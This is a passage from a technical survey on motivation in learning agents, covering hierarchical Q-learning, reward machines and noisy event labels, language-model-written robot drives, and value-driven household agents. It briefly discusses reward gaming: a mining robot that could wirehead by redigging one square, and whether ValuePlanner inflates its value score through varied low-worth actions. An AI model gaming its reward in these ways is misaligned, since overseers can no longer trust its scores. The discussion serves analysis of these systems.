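Hierarchical deep Q-learning (h-DQN), an early design of this kind, stacks two deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate Q-values (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016, *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The upper network receives the scene and picks a goal from a list. The lower network receives the scene and the goal, and chooses actions until the agent reaches the goal or the episode ends. A small program checks whether the agent has reached the goal and, if so, gives the lower network an intrinsic reward. Kulkarni and colleagues call this program an "internal critic", although it predicts nothing. The upper network learns from the task's own reward.

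Their first test shows why this helps. The agent starts at position 2 in a row of six, and the episode ends when it reaches position 1. The reward is 1 if the agent has visited position 6 by then, and 0.01 otherwise. Moving left always works, but an attempt to move right sends the agent left half the time. An agent that always tries to go right reaches position 6 first one time in five, so the best possible average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. Ordinary Q-learning learned to go straight to position 1, which gave it a reward of 0.01. The two-level agent, which could choose any position as its goal, averaged about 0.13.

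The harder test was the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb down ladders and get past a skull to reach a key worth 100 points. Opening a door with the key earns another 300. A plain deep Q-network scored 0 and the best earlier deep-learning system averaged 4.16, because random play almost never reaches the key. h-DQN scored about 400 points per episode after about 2.3 million steps of training on randomly chosen goals and another 2 million steps of training both networks together.

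Part of this gain came from knowledge that the plain network didn't have. Kulkarni and colleagues built an object detector that identified the game's ladders, doors and key as possible goals. A follow-up, *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), again trained the lower network on chosen locations in the first room before training it to earn points. Agents with no written goals have since scored far higher across the whole game, so the game is no longer evidence that hard exploration needs written goals.

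h-DQN is still easier to interpret than a plain network, because an observer can see which goals it chooses. In one test run, it chose the key as its goal, died on the skull, then chose a ladder, the key and a door in turn. But the reason it chose the ladder first on the second attempt is in the weights of the upper network.

### Delivering coffee with a reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write down the order of the goals as well. A *reward machine* is a short list of states with rules for moving between them. Formally, a simple reward machine consists of

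⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

where U is the set of states, u₀ the starting state and F the set of final states. If the machine is in state u and the events σ occur, δᵤ(u, σ) is its next state and δᵣ(u, σ) is the reward. The events have names, such as "coffee" for reaching a coffee machine.

In their main example, an agent on a grid has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
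|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | Coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Decoration | End | 0 |
| u₀ | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | Office | End | 1 |
| u₁ | Decoration | End | 0 |
| u₁ | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the agent walks through the office first. The machine is in u₀, which has no special rule for "office", so it stays in u₀ and the reward is 0. The agent then reaches a coffee machine, and the state changes from u₀ to u₁. When the agent returns to the office, it earns 1 and the episode ends. Because the same square gives a reward of 0 on the first visit and 1 on the second, a learner that knows only its location cannot predict the reward. The policy therefore receives both the location and the machine state.

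A machine of this kind also prevents the repeated pick-ups in Metoyer's experiment. It could reward an agent for picking up the key and then move to a state in which it rewards only opening the door.

Because the rules are explicit, the agent can learn about one machine state while it is in another. When it enters the office without coffee, a program works out what the same step would have meant in each state:

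- In u₀, the reward is 0 and the machine stays in u₀.
- In u₁, the reward is 1 and the task ends.

The learner trains on both. If its Q-values start at 0 and its learning rate is 0.5, the value of stepping into the office with coffee rises to 0.5, even though the agent has never carried any. With γ = 0.9, the next time the agent enters the square just before the office, the value of that step with coffee rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. By the time the agent finds coffee, it has already learned part of the route to the office. This calculation assumes the agent moves the same way with and without coffee. If a full cup slowed it down, the program's description of the environment would have to include the cup.

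Toro Icarte and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each move between machine states. This often learned faster at first, but each policy took the fastest route to its own subgoal, regardless of what came next. In the office, the agent went to the nearest coffee machine even when another was on a shorter overall route. With separate policies, a simulated cheetah that had to run back and forth between two points kept overshooting them and completed about 6 laps per episode. With one shared policy and reused experience, it learned to slow down before each turn and completed about 9.

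The faster cheetah's behavior is a little harder to explain from its current subgoal. An observer who reads only "reach point A" can't see why it brakes before point A, and also has to read the next step in the machine.

Designers can add bonuses for progress through the machine in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, an agent that steps on a decoration before it has coffee gets a bonus of 0.9. An agent that wanders forever without coffee gets 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting, so breaking the decoration gains the agent nothing over wandering. The bonuses helped most of the learners in the grid worlds, but made every learner worse when a single network had to learn ten tasks that involved touching moving balls.

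### How much the machine helps

Over 60 runs in the office world, the learner that reused experience found the best policy for four tasks much sooner than ordinary Q-learning. The gap was larger in a Minecraft-like grid where rewards were rarer. An ordinary learner controlling the cheetah was no better than random on the lap task after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing. The ordinary learner also received the machine state in all these comparisons, so the gains come from using the machine's rules during training. The comparisons don't measure the benefit of having a machine at all.

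*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with and without a reward machine. A deep Q-network with a machine solved three long puzzles, including KeyCorridor, with near-perfect reward. The same network made no progress on its own or with a curiosity bonus, and neither did a language model that chose the actions itself. In a 3D world similar to Minecraft, agents trained with PPO and a machine consistently gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond, while PPO alone made minimal progress. Each result is an average of only three runs.

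Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, report success rates for agents that learned from images in three simulated worlds. The agents without a machine either imitated recorded behaviour or learned from a vision-language model that judged progress on the whole task. The table gives the best of them for five of the twelve tasks:

| Task | Best agent without a machine | Agent with a machine |
|---|---|---|
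| Grid: visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 31% | 100% |
| Grid: visit six objects in a set colour order | 0% | 98% |
| Robot arm: open a drawer and a window | 73% | 98% |
| Robot arm: put a cube in a drawer | 6% | 87% |
| 3D world: collect a ball, a box and another ball | 44% | 93% |

The machine seems to help partly by serving as a memory. Parac and Ardon asked the vision-language model to rate progress on "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" from shuffled images. The ratings correlated at 0.54 with the images' true order. When they used the model's own labels to split the episode at the triangle and had the model rate each part separately, the correlation rose to 0.99.

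A written reward machine already specifies which steps to take and in what order, so a learner without one starts at a disadvantage. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, ran a fairer comparison in which the agent had to learn the machine too. The baseline was PPO with a recurrent network, which has its own memory, and it received the same information about events. The agent with the machine solved all three office tasks and all three ball-touching tasks when its sensors were accurate. The baseline never reliably solved any of the office tasks, learned two of the ball-touching tasks more slowly, and made no progress on the third.

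### Turning observations into named events

The machine reacts to events such as "coffee", but a robot receives camera images and sensor readings. A *labelling function* turns each step into the set of named events that have just occurred:

L(s, a, s′) → {coffee}

Here the agent took action a in situation s and ended up in s′. In a grid world, a programmer can look up which square the agent is on. In a household, the labelling function might be a neural network that decides from an image whether the parcel is in the tray. The machine's grounding depends on this function, so errors in its labels make the rules in the table above less reliable.

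Even a very accurate detector can often give false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time, on a grid with 2 coffee machines among 108 squares. Suppose the agent makes 10,800 visits, spread evenly over the grid. It visits a coffee machine 200 times, and the sensor detects the coffee on 198 of those visits. The sensor also gives a false alarm on 106 of the other 10,600 visits. Only 198 of the 304 alarms are real, so after an alarm the agent should be 65 per cent sure that it has found coffee.

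In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what agents do when the labels are uncertain. A mining robot earns a reward for digging up gold and taking it to a depot, but it can only estimate whether each square holds gold or worthless iron pyrite. The simplest way to track the reward machine's state is to treat any label with a probability above 50 per cent as true. With this method, the robot often dug at a nearby square with an estimated 60 per cent chance of gold, dug up pyrite, and took it straight to the depot.

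A more careful method keeps a probability for each machine state, but it can fail if it treats every label as new evidence. At a square with a 30 per cent chance of gold, the robot's belief that it has gold rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after two digs and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 after five. The true chance remains 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the square contains gold, but the robot kept digging in the same place.

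Li and colleagues found similar failures in larger worlds. A simulated car had only a forward-facing camera and got a penalty for running a red light. With the simplest method, it often reversed through the light, because it couldn't see the light while reversing and couldn't represent the possibility that it had just broken the rule. In another task, an agent had to clean a kitchen and then leave the house. Each chore had a small chance of being done already, and the second method counted that chance again at every step, so the agent often stayed in the foyer while its estimate that the kitchen was clean kept rising. An engineer who read the machine's state would also have wrongly concluded that the kitchen was clean.

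These agents received the true rewards during training, so their mistaken beliefs misled them but earned them no reward. Parac and colleagues instead base the reward on the change in the agent's estimated probability of having finished the task. If the mining robot were rewarded this way, digging five times at the doubtful square and then going to the depot would earn it 0.83, although it would have gold only 30 per cent of the time. It could therefore wirehead by digging repeatedly at the same square.

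The most successful method in Li and colleagues' experiments estimates the machine's state from the agent's whole history, so repeated digs at one square count only once. It did about as well as an agent with perfect labels in every world, but outside the mining example it required a neural network trained on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true machine states. The states still have readable names, but the network estimates which one is current.

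### How errors affect longer tasks

Errors matter more as tasks get longer, because one missed or false event can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the task. Parac and colleagues compared their method, which tracks uncertainty, with an older one that treats every label as correct. The older method learned the office tasks well with perfect sensors but did worse with noisy ones. On a route with four stops, it did not converge when the sensors were noisy.

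Their own method worked well when an alarm was right 90 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, it learned routes of up to three stops but did worse with four and much worse with five. When they replaced the artificial sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes, even agents with a correct handwritten machine fell short of the best performance.

Labelling errors can also be concentrated in a few events. Parac and Ardon used the vision-language model Gemma-4-31B as the labelling function. On eleven of their twelve tasks, the agents did about as well as agents with true labels. On the other task, which was to close and lock a drawer and a window, success fell from 97 to 53 per cent. The model was particularly bad at recognising that a drawer or window was closed. Average accuracy over all events would have hidden this problem.

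Written knowledge about the world can compensate for some labelling mistakes. Parac and Ardon's machines include the fact that a locked drawer must be unlocked before it opens, so a false "drawer open" label can't finish the task early. The agents also keep a probability for each machine state and take into account which events can occur together. On the task of opening the drawer and the window, they succeeded 98 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when they treated every label as correct. Parac and Ardon first had to measure the error rate for each event on episodes with known labels.

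### Machines from data and from language models

Writing a reward machine takes expertise, so researchers have looked for ways to generate one. Parac and colleagues record episodes and search for a simple set of rules that explains which ones succeeded, failed or remained unfinished. Because the labels are noisy, their program samples several possible versions of each episode and gives more weight to those that come up often. If the current machine explains new episodes too poorly, the program learns another and restarts policy training.

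Rules learned from noisy rewards would describe the noise as well as the task unless the method allowed for noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2022) notes that this leads to impractically large reward machines. The simplest remedy it describes is to repeat each sequence of events and average the rewards before looking for the rules. However, *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the smallest machine isn't necessarily the best when the agent can't observe everything.

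In one of Parac and colleagues' tests, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. With several noisy sensors, small probabilities of having finished the task added up over the steps, and the handwritten machine could end an episode too early. The learned machine let them add up more slowly. This helps performance but makes the machine harder to interpret, because some of its rules may compensate for noisy sensors rather than describe the task.

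Language models can write a reward machine directly from a description of the task. In Creus Castanver and colleagues' system, GPT-4o produces the machine, Python code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each state. A second model critiques the result over several rounds, and a person can correct or approve it. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also splits tasks into short stages. It argues that earlier systems, which used a language model to write one reward function for the whole task, produced very complex code and often needed human feedback or a long search.

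Parac and Ardon checked how reliable this step is. In 114 of 120 attempts, Gemma-4-31B wrote a machine equivalent to the expert's. The other six were malformed. That is better than producing well-formed machines for the wrong task, which would run normally, because a program can reject malformed machines before training. Their task descriptions were precise, such as "Place the cube into the drawer". For "Tidy the living room", the model would have to define what counts as tidy. They trained their policies on the experts' machines, so the success rates in the table above don't measure the whole process from sentence to behaviour.

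### Reading and editing the steps

With a working labelling function, an engineer can see which subgoal the agent should be pursuing, what it has already done and what comes next. The engineer can reorder the subgoals with a few edits, but a policy that has already been trained may not respond to the change, as with an edited set point.

Creus Castanver and colleagues found a way around this for some edits. Their policy receives the current state's instruction as a numerical code, and phrases with similar meanings have similar codes. They trained an agent on two tasks, then gave it a machine for a third that combined familiar subgoals such as picking up a blue key. The agent solved the new task without further training. This is direct evidence of controllability, since changing the written task was enough to produce the intended behaviour. However, it covers only new combinations of subgoals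 that the agent had practised in the same kind of world.

The machine specifies much less about how the agent reaches each subgoal. In the coffee task, the rules forbid stepping on decorations because "decoration" is a named event. Spilling coffee on the carpet is not a named event, so it isn't penalized, and an engineer can't predict from the rules whether the agent will do it. The network may also have learned something slightly different from "pick up a blue key" that happened to work in training.

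Large reward machines are also hard to read. The machine for cleaning the kitchen needs a different state for every combination of finished chores. Three chores give 8 combinations, and Li and colleagues leave the diagram out of their paper because of its size. Ten chores would give 1,024. Reward machines can't keep an unlimited count either, such as how many times the agent has visited a room.

A reward machine gives an agent goals but no drives, because it specifies the next step without any measure of urgency. If the household robot is in the state "parcel in tray", it will head for the kitchen whether its battery is at 60 per cent or 2. An engineer could add the event "battery below 30 per cent", but would have to choose that threshold by hand, as in the BDI systems. The engineer would also have to add states so that the robot remembers where to resume, which would increase the coffee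 task's working states from two to four. Once the machine reaches a final state, the agent has nothing left to pursue. Some machines avoid this by looping, as in a patrol task, but they repeat the same steps regardless of what the agent needs.

h-DQN is slightly closer to having drives, because its upper network values the same goal differently in different situations. Those values come from the game score, however, and no named need lies behind them.

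Designers could combine the two approaches by using written drives to select between reward machines, much as CLARION uses drives to select between goals. A low battery would then activate the machine for docking, and a request would activate the one for fetching the parcel. In its general form, a reward machine can also attach a reward function to each state, so the docking state could reward the robot for reducing its energy drive. None of the experiments described here tested this combination.

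## Drives and values put into words: a robot and a household agent

Reward machines list the steps of a task but have no measure of how urgent the task is. e-MDB, a robot architecture from a group at the University of A Coruña, gives each user request its own drives. Engineers used to write these drives by hand, but the group now has language models write them from ordinary sentences. Some agents in simulated homes depend on language models even more. Their designers list desires or values, and a language model works out what these require each time the agent plans.

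### Purposes, needs and missions

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) supply the concepts behind the robot in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*. A human *purpose* is what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid wherever it works, such as "Sort the fruit into different containers". Goals are specific to a particular place, such as bananas in the basket and pineapples in the crate in one kitchen, or apples in the pot and pears on the plate in another.

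The robot must have its own internal version of each purpose. Baldassarre and colleagues call this a *need* if the designers build it in and a *mission* if the robot acquires it later, usually from a user. Needs include quantities with a set point, such as battery charge, and standing tasks, such as collecting pictures of fruit to train a classifier.

The framework divides the problem of keeping such a robot useful into four parts. Suppose someone asks the household robot to leave the post where they will see it:

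- *Alignment* means that the mission matches what the person meant. It fails if the robot thinks "post" includes the parcel.
- *Arbitration* is the choice between purposes. It fails if the robot charges all evening and leaves the post for tomorrow.
- *Grounding* links the purpose to states of this particular house. It fails if the robot picks a shelf above the person's eye level.
- *Competence* is the skill to bring those states about. It fails if the robot drops the letters.

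When a robot's mission is written in natural language, it can be the same sentence as the person's purpose. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that the person and the robot may still ground that sentence differently, so sharing it does not guarantee alignment.

One example of the framework is an imaginary robot whose user wants it to visit people during the day. The mission gives 1 point for each daytime visit. The robot also visits people at night, because the mission has no penalty for this. The user then adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night, so a robot that both visits and recharges at night can score −9. These numbers are easy to read, but the user notices the missing rule only by watching the robot.

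To settle conflicts between purposes, Baldassarre and colleagues suggest either a strict order, with safety first, or priorities that change with the circumstances. They advise designers to adjust the priorities between purposes and leave the scoring within each purpose unchanged. That would make edits easier to interpret, since a robot that suddenly neglected the post would be doing so because its priorities had changed, not because delivery was scored differently.

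### What e-MDB does with a drive

Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, describe the drives that e-MDB uses. The drive for need j is

Dⱼ = fⱼ(xₜ − nⱼ)

where xₜ is the robot's current internal state, nⱼ is the state in which the need is met, and fⱼ is a function that the designer chooses. With a steep function, a small shortfall already produces a strong drive.

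The robot discovers its own goals, as in MicroPsi. A goal is any situation that the robot finds lowers a drive. For example, the robot may find that being plugged into the socket by the window lowers its energy drive, and the size of the drop is that goal's *utility*. The robot then uses a model of the world to predict the result of each available action, and picks the action whose result has the highest utility. It also has "cognitive" drives, such as one for novelty, so that it practises skills before they are useful for a task. A robot that pushes an apple around the table may therefore be following its novelty drive rather than the user's request.

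The formula depends only on the current state, so the drive goes back up when someone undoes what the robot has done. This is right for "keep the hall clear" but wrong for "bring me the parcel" if the drive measures the distance between the parcel and the kitchen. If the owner took the parcel up to the bedroom the next day, the robot would have a reason to carry it back down.

Whether the robot acts on the renewed drive also depends on whether its mission is still active. Baldassarre and colleagues exclude purposes about maintaining a state from their framework for simplicity, and the papers on language-written drives don't specify whether e-MDB retires a completed mission. A designer could settle this by adding a written item to each mission that states whether the mission ends when the robot fulfils it or continues until someone cancels it.

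### From a request to a Python expression

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, turn a request into drives in three stages:

1. **Clarification.** A language model reads the request, sometimes with a description of a photo, and asks the user questions. It rewrites the request as a detailed paragraph, and the user decides when the paragraph is right.
2. **Missions.** A model splits the paragraph into end states. Each has a label, such as "object_in_hand", and a weight.
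3. **Drives.** A model writes a Python expression for each mission. The expression should be zero only when the robot has fulfilled the mission, and should rise smoothly as the situation gets further from it.

The robot starts the conversation because its designers gave it an "alignment need", which stays unmet until the robot has a clear version of the user's purpose. The small open model phi4:14b handles clarification and missions, and GPT-4.1 writes the drives. Both were well behind the best models when the paper appeared, so a current model might make fewer mistakes.

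Once the language models have written the drives, e-MDB computes them with ordinary arithmetic and no further help from the models. An engineer can read every expression before the robot moves. The user sees less, because Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues designed the system for people who know nothing about drives. The user approves the paragraph, and the models write the missions and drives afterwards.

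### Forty-five vague requests

The tests used three tasks: placing a red and a green apple on opposite sides of a table, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote 15 vague requests for each task, such as "Place the apples where they belong". They used cosine similarity to compare the paragraph from the clarification stage with an ideal description written by hand. This measure compares numerical codes for the meanings of two texts and equals 1 when the codes point in the same direction.

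The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. When the model could not ask questions, adding a photo of the intended result raised the scores, significantly for the apples and the sorting task. Dialogue raised them further, to consistently high values on all three tasks, with or without a photo. With dialogue, the photo mainly saved time. Conversations averaged 3 rounds with a photo and 4.5 without, and some text-only conversations took as many as 11. Users in long conversations may well approve a paragraph just to end the questions.

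Cosine similarity is a weak test of whether the robot has understood. A paragraph that put the red apple on the left instead of the right would share nearly all its words with the ideal description, so it would probably score well. An expert's manual check of the missions and drives was more informative. Dialogue clearly increased the share of valid missions, so the group tested drives only on requests that had been through dialogue. The drives for sorting cylinders were mostly valid, but those for stacking were invalid in 6 of 15 cases.

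Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues blame ambiguity that remained after the conversation, since a complicated task needs more description. The hand-written description of stacking supports this, as it led to valid drives much more often. But complexity may not be the whole explanation. In *Motivational System for the Discovery of Missions in Autonomous Robots*, Cerdas-Vargas, Fallas-Hernández and colleagues tested a 2025 version of the system on the same three tasks. It produced valid drives 84 per cent of the time on average, with the highest rate for stacking (94 per cent) and the lowest for sorting cylinders (76 per cent).

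Repeated runs of the mission and drive stages gave essentially the same valid drives when the description was clear, but often gave different drives, some of them invalid, when it was ambiguous. This variation could help engineers catch errors without an expert. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues suggest that the robot could treat it as a sign that the request is unclear and ask the user more questions, but they haven't built this in yet.

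Checking whether repeated runs agree would miss any misunderstanding that the model repeats every time. Suppose the user stands across the table from the robot and asks it to put the red apple on the right, meaning the user's right. If the model always takes "right" to mean the robot's right, ten runs will produce ten identical drives, and the robot will put the apple on the wrong side every time.

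### When the apples are sorted

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues print the missions and drives for the ideal description of the apple task, in slightly simplified form. The description has the robot move the red apple to the right side of the table, where x is above 0.5, and then the green apple to the left. There are four missions. Two are to have an apple in the hand, with a weight of 0.2 for the red apple and 0.6 for the green one. Their drives have the same form:

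|gripper − 1| + |x_hand − x_apple| + |y_hand − y_apple|

The other two missions are to have each apple on its own side of the table. The red apple's drive is max(0, 0.5 − x_red), weighted 0.4, and the green apple's drive is max(0, x_green − 0.5), weighted 0.8.

The gripper variable is 1 when the robot is holding something and 0 when it isn't. Each drive does roughly what its label suggests, but a problem arises when the robot has finished.

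Suppose the red apple is at x = 0.8 and the green one at x = 0.2, both halfway up the tabletop, and the empty hand is between them at x = 0.5. The table compares this state with one in which the robot has put the red apple down but is still holding the green one in its place on the left.

| | Both apples placed, hand empty | Both apples in place, green one still in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
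| Red apple on the right | 0 | 0 |
| Green apple in hand | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 0 |
| Green apple on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 1.3 = 1.04 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The user would consider the job done in the first column, but two drives are still well above zero. A robot that tried to lower the weighted total would pick up the green apple again and keep holding it. It could lower the total further by moving both apples towards the middle of the table. With the red apple at 0.55 and the green one at 0.45, still in the hand, the total is 0.02. The four drives can't all reach zero at once, because the hand would have to be at both apples at the same time.

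This problem is hard to notice when checking the drives one by one, as the expert did, because each expression is correct for its own mission. The mistake is treating "in hand", an intermediate step, as something the robot should always pursue. A reward machine would avoid this by moving to a new state after the grasp. e-MDB can also generate subgoals itself, so the models could omit the "in hand" missions and let the robot discover that it has to pick up an apple before moving it.

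The "in hand" drives also have readable but poorly grounded labels, because they measure something slightly different from what the labels describe. The gripper variable doesn't record which object the robot is holding, and the expression ignores height. In this simplified form, a robot holding a spoon directly above the red apple would have a "red apple in hand" drive of zero.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues define a weight as a mission's relative importance for the user's purpose, but in the apple example they explain that later missions get higher weights to reflect the order of the task. The green apple's weight on the table is 0.8 and the red apple's is 0.4, although the green apple isn't twice as important to the user.

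The two meanings can lead to different behaviour. At the start, with each apple on the wrong side and the hand empty in the middle, both "in hand" drives are 1.3. Multiplying them by their weights gives 0.26 for the red apple and 0.78 for the green one. A robot that acted on the strongest weighted drive would start with the green apple, although the description puts the red one first. If the energy drive were 0.5, the same robot would interrupt charging to pick up the green apple but not the red one. An engineer changing a weight therefore needs to know whether e-MDB will treat it as importance, as order, or as a mix of both.

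### Drives on a working robot

In the full test, Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues gave a robot the purpose of putting a red cylinder in a box and pressing a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, the robot consistently reached its goal in 3 or 4 iterations, close to the minimum possible. Exploration based on novelty alone would be expected to be less direct.

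In the 2025 simulation of a similar task, Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues gave the robot ready-made skills for picking up the cylinder, putting it in the basket and pressing the button, so it had less to learn. The robot used one skill per iteration. It chose skills at random at first and found the right order after about ten repetitions. It succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time, and most failures happened when an object left the camera's view.

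These runs show that language models can write drives good enough to put a few skills in the right order. The measure was the number of iterations needed to succeed, so a robot whose drives then led it to take the cylinder back out of the box would have scored just as well.

Nobody edited a drive during the tests either, although it would be easy to do. Changing 0.5 to 0.7 in the red apple's drive should make the robot place the apple further to the right without changing its other behavior. The robot might be slow to respond, because e-MDB stores goals that have lowered a drive. It could keep putting the apple at 0.6 until it learned that this was no longer enough.

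### Household agents with desires

In the robot, language models write the drives and then have no further part in motivation. In simulations of human daily life, the model usually stays involved throughout. An early example is *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023), a platform for characters run by language models. It adds basic needs such as hunger, health and energy, along with emotions and closeness to other characters, and the characters adapt their activities and conversations to these.

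Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into the Desire-driven Autonomous Agent (D2A) in *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*. D2A has 11 desires, each with a level from 0 to 10 that decays over time and a target that depends on the agent's personality. A language model puts the levels into words, proposes several activities, picks one, and updates the levels afterwards.

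Suppose D2A has a desire for cleanliness with a target of 8 and a current level of 3. The model might describe the agent as rather dirty, consider a shower, a nap and a meal, and choose the shower. It then estimates how much the shower helped and updates the level. If the new level is 7, the desire nearly disappears. Mikeda and Goertzel's complaint that D2A keeps its desires in text prompts is only partly fair, because the levels are persistent numbers with targets. But the same model both chooses the shower and rates its effect, so if it overrates showers, the cleanliness level could rise to 7 while the agent is still dirty.

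Researchers have since tried other sources of motivation. According to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), one agent checks its choices with a "value verifier" trained on human data, and another takes into account how much it cares about other agents' outcomes. *Who and Where Am I?* (2026) describes EmbodiedHuman, an agent that adds values to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model.

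### ValuePlanner's seven values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, argue that needs such as hunger make an agent reactive. If the agent is hungry and the room is a mess, it has to decide which matters more, and they think this takes a stable set of values. Their agent, ValuePlanner, has seven:

| Value | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Physiological security | Food, rest and bodily comfort |
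| Environmental security | Safe, predictable and orderly surroundings |
| Hedonism | Immediate pleasure |
| Stimulation | Novelty and exploration |
| Achievement | Knowledge, skill and finished projects |
| Stewardship | Care for the home and the things in it |
| Enrichment | Turning routine activities into rituals |

The list is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. Because their agent lives alone, Zhang and colleagues dropped power, tradition and universalism, and merged benevolence and conformity into stewardship. That merger would cause problems for the household robot, which lives with people. If its owner asked for medicine that the house rules keep locked away, concern for the owner could conflict with respect for the rules, and a single weight for stewardship couldn't specify which should take priority.

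A *persona* is a list of seven weights, one for each value. The agent's objective is to maximise the total value gain over everything it does:

ΔV = Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ · ΔVᵢ,ₜ

Here wᵢ is the weight of value i, and ΔVᵢ,ₜ is how much step t improves matters by that value's standard. This example has invented numbers and only two values:

| | Clean the kitchen | Play a game |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in stewardship | 6 | 0 |
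| Gain in hedonism | −1 | 6 |
| Total for a "steward" (weights 0.9 and 0.2) | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Total for a "hedonist" (weights 0.2 and 0.9) | 0.3 | 5.4 |

In principle, then, an engineer can turn one character into the other by swapping two numbers.

The weights never change, so they are not drives. An exhausted agent and a rested one have the same weight on physiological security. The agent's energy and hunger are separate numbers, and only a language model accounts for urgency, by rating sleep as more beneficial for an exhausted agent.

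### From values to actions

ValuePlanner uses a language model to decide what to do and a symbolic planner to work out how to do it. One copy of GPT-4.1, the generator, proposes a list of subgoals, each a formal description of a lasting state, such as a cup being full. A second copy, the critic, checks the list for missed opportunities, bad trade-offs and inefficient steps, and the generator then revises it. The main experiments use four rounds of critique and revision.

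A program called Fast Downward then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to each subgoal. To fill a cup, for example, the agent might have to walk to the kitchen, pick up the cup and turn on the tap. The planner uses the preconditions and effects of every action, so it rejects a subgoal that requires the agent to sit on a desk if desks aren't listed as seats. A failed search proves that a subgoal is unreachable only if the planner has ruled out every possibility. Zhang and colleagues describe a failed search as proof, but they stop the planner after 15 seconds. After each subgoal, GPT-4.1 reviews the remaining subgoals and may merge, reorder or delete them.

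This half of the system is easy to interpret. An engineer can trace every movement to an action and every action to a subgoal, and can check that the action was needed. The conversational OpenPsi design aims for something similar by choosing a named act before writing any text. However, the planner checks only whether the agent can reach a subgoal and has no information about whether the subgoal serves the agent's values.

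### Higher value gain, similar alignment

Zhang and colleagues tested ValuePlanner in TongSim, a simulated home with 94 objects. They used five personas, each with two starting conditions, such as rested and full or exhausted and hungry. GPT-5-thinking scored each step of the agent's behaviour on all seven values, and a program multiplied the scores by the persona's weights to get the value gain. GPT-5-thinking also ranked the persona's priorities based on the agent's behaviour. "Preference alignment" measures how closely this ranking matched the real one, with 1 for a perfect match.

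| Agent | Value gain | Preference alignment | Different types of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (one subgoal at a time) | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion (a full plan, repaired after failures) | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve (one full plan, no revision) | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A, as rebuilt for this test | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

ValuePlanner has by far the highest value gain, although its scores varied a lot, with a reported spread of about 7 around the average. The comparison is between ways of planning, with the same motives throughout. The D2A in the table receives the same seven values as ValuePlanner, writes three plans and picks the best. It has no desires that decay and no levels to restore, so the result isn't evidence that values work better than desires.

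The critic accounts for most of the difference. Without it, ValuePlanner's gain was 12.42, about the same as the gains of the other agents that plan ahead. Two rounds of criticism raised it to 14.61 and four rounds to 17.08.

The extra gain may come mainly from doing more things. Dividing each agent's value gain by its number of action types gives 1.05 for ReAct, 1.06 for ValuePlanner, 1.09 for Reflexion, 1.11 for Plan-and-Solve and 1.18 for the rebuilt D2A. These are only ratios of averages, but they are close. The total adds up the gains from every step, and the critic is instructed to look for opportunities the plan has ignored, so criticised plans would plausibly be fuller and score higher.

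Zhang and colleagues use the variety of actions as evidence against reward hacking, since an agent that had found one high-scoring action would just repeat it. But their scoring gives less and less credit for repetition, so an agent inflating its score would also show high variety, by doing many different things that each look slightly worthwhile.

On preference alignment, which measures how clearly an agent's behaviour reflects its persona, ValuePlanner scored 0.80 and ReAct 0.81, although ReAct gained less than half as much value. So a language model that reads the seven weights and picks one subgoal at a time expresses them about as well as the full architecture does.

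Even these alignment scores may be too high. GPT-5-thinking is instructed to ignore the explicit table of weights and rely on the behaviour, which implies that the table is in its input. The table contains the answers, and the model may not ignore it completely.

### Leaving out the adjustments

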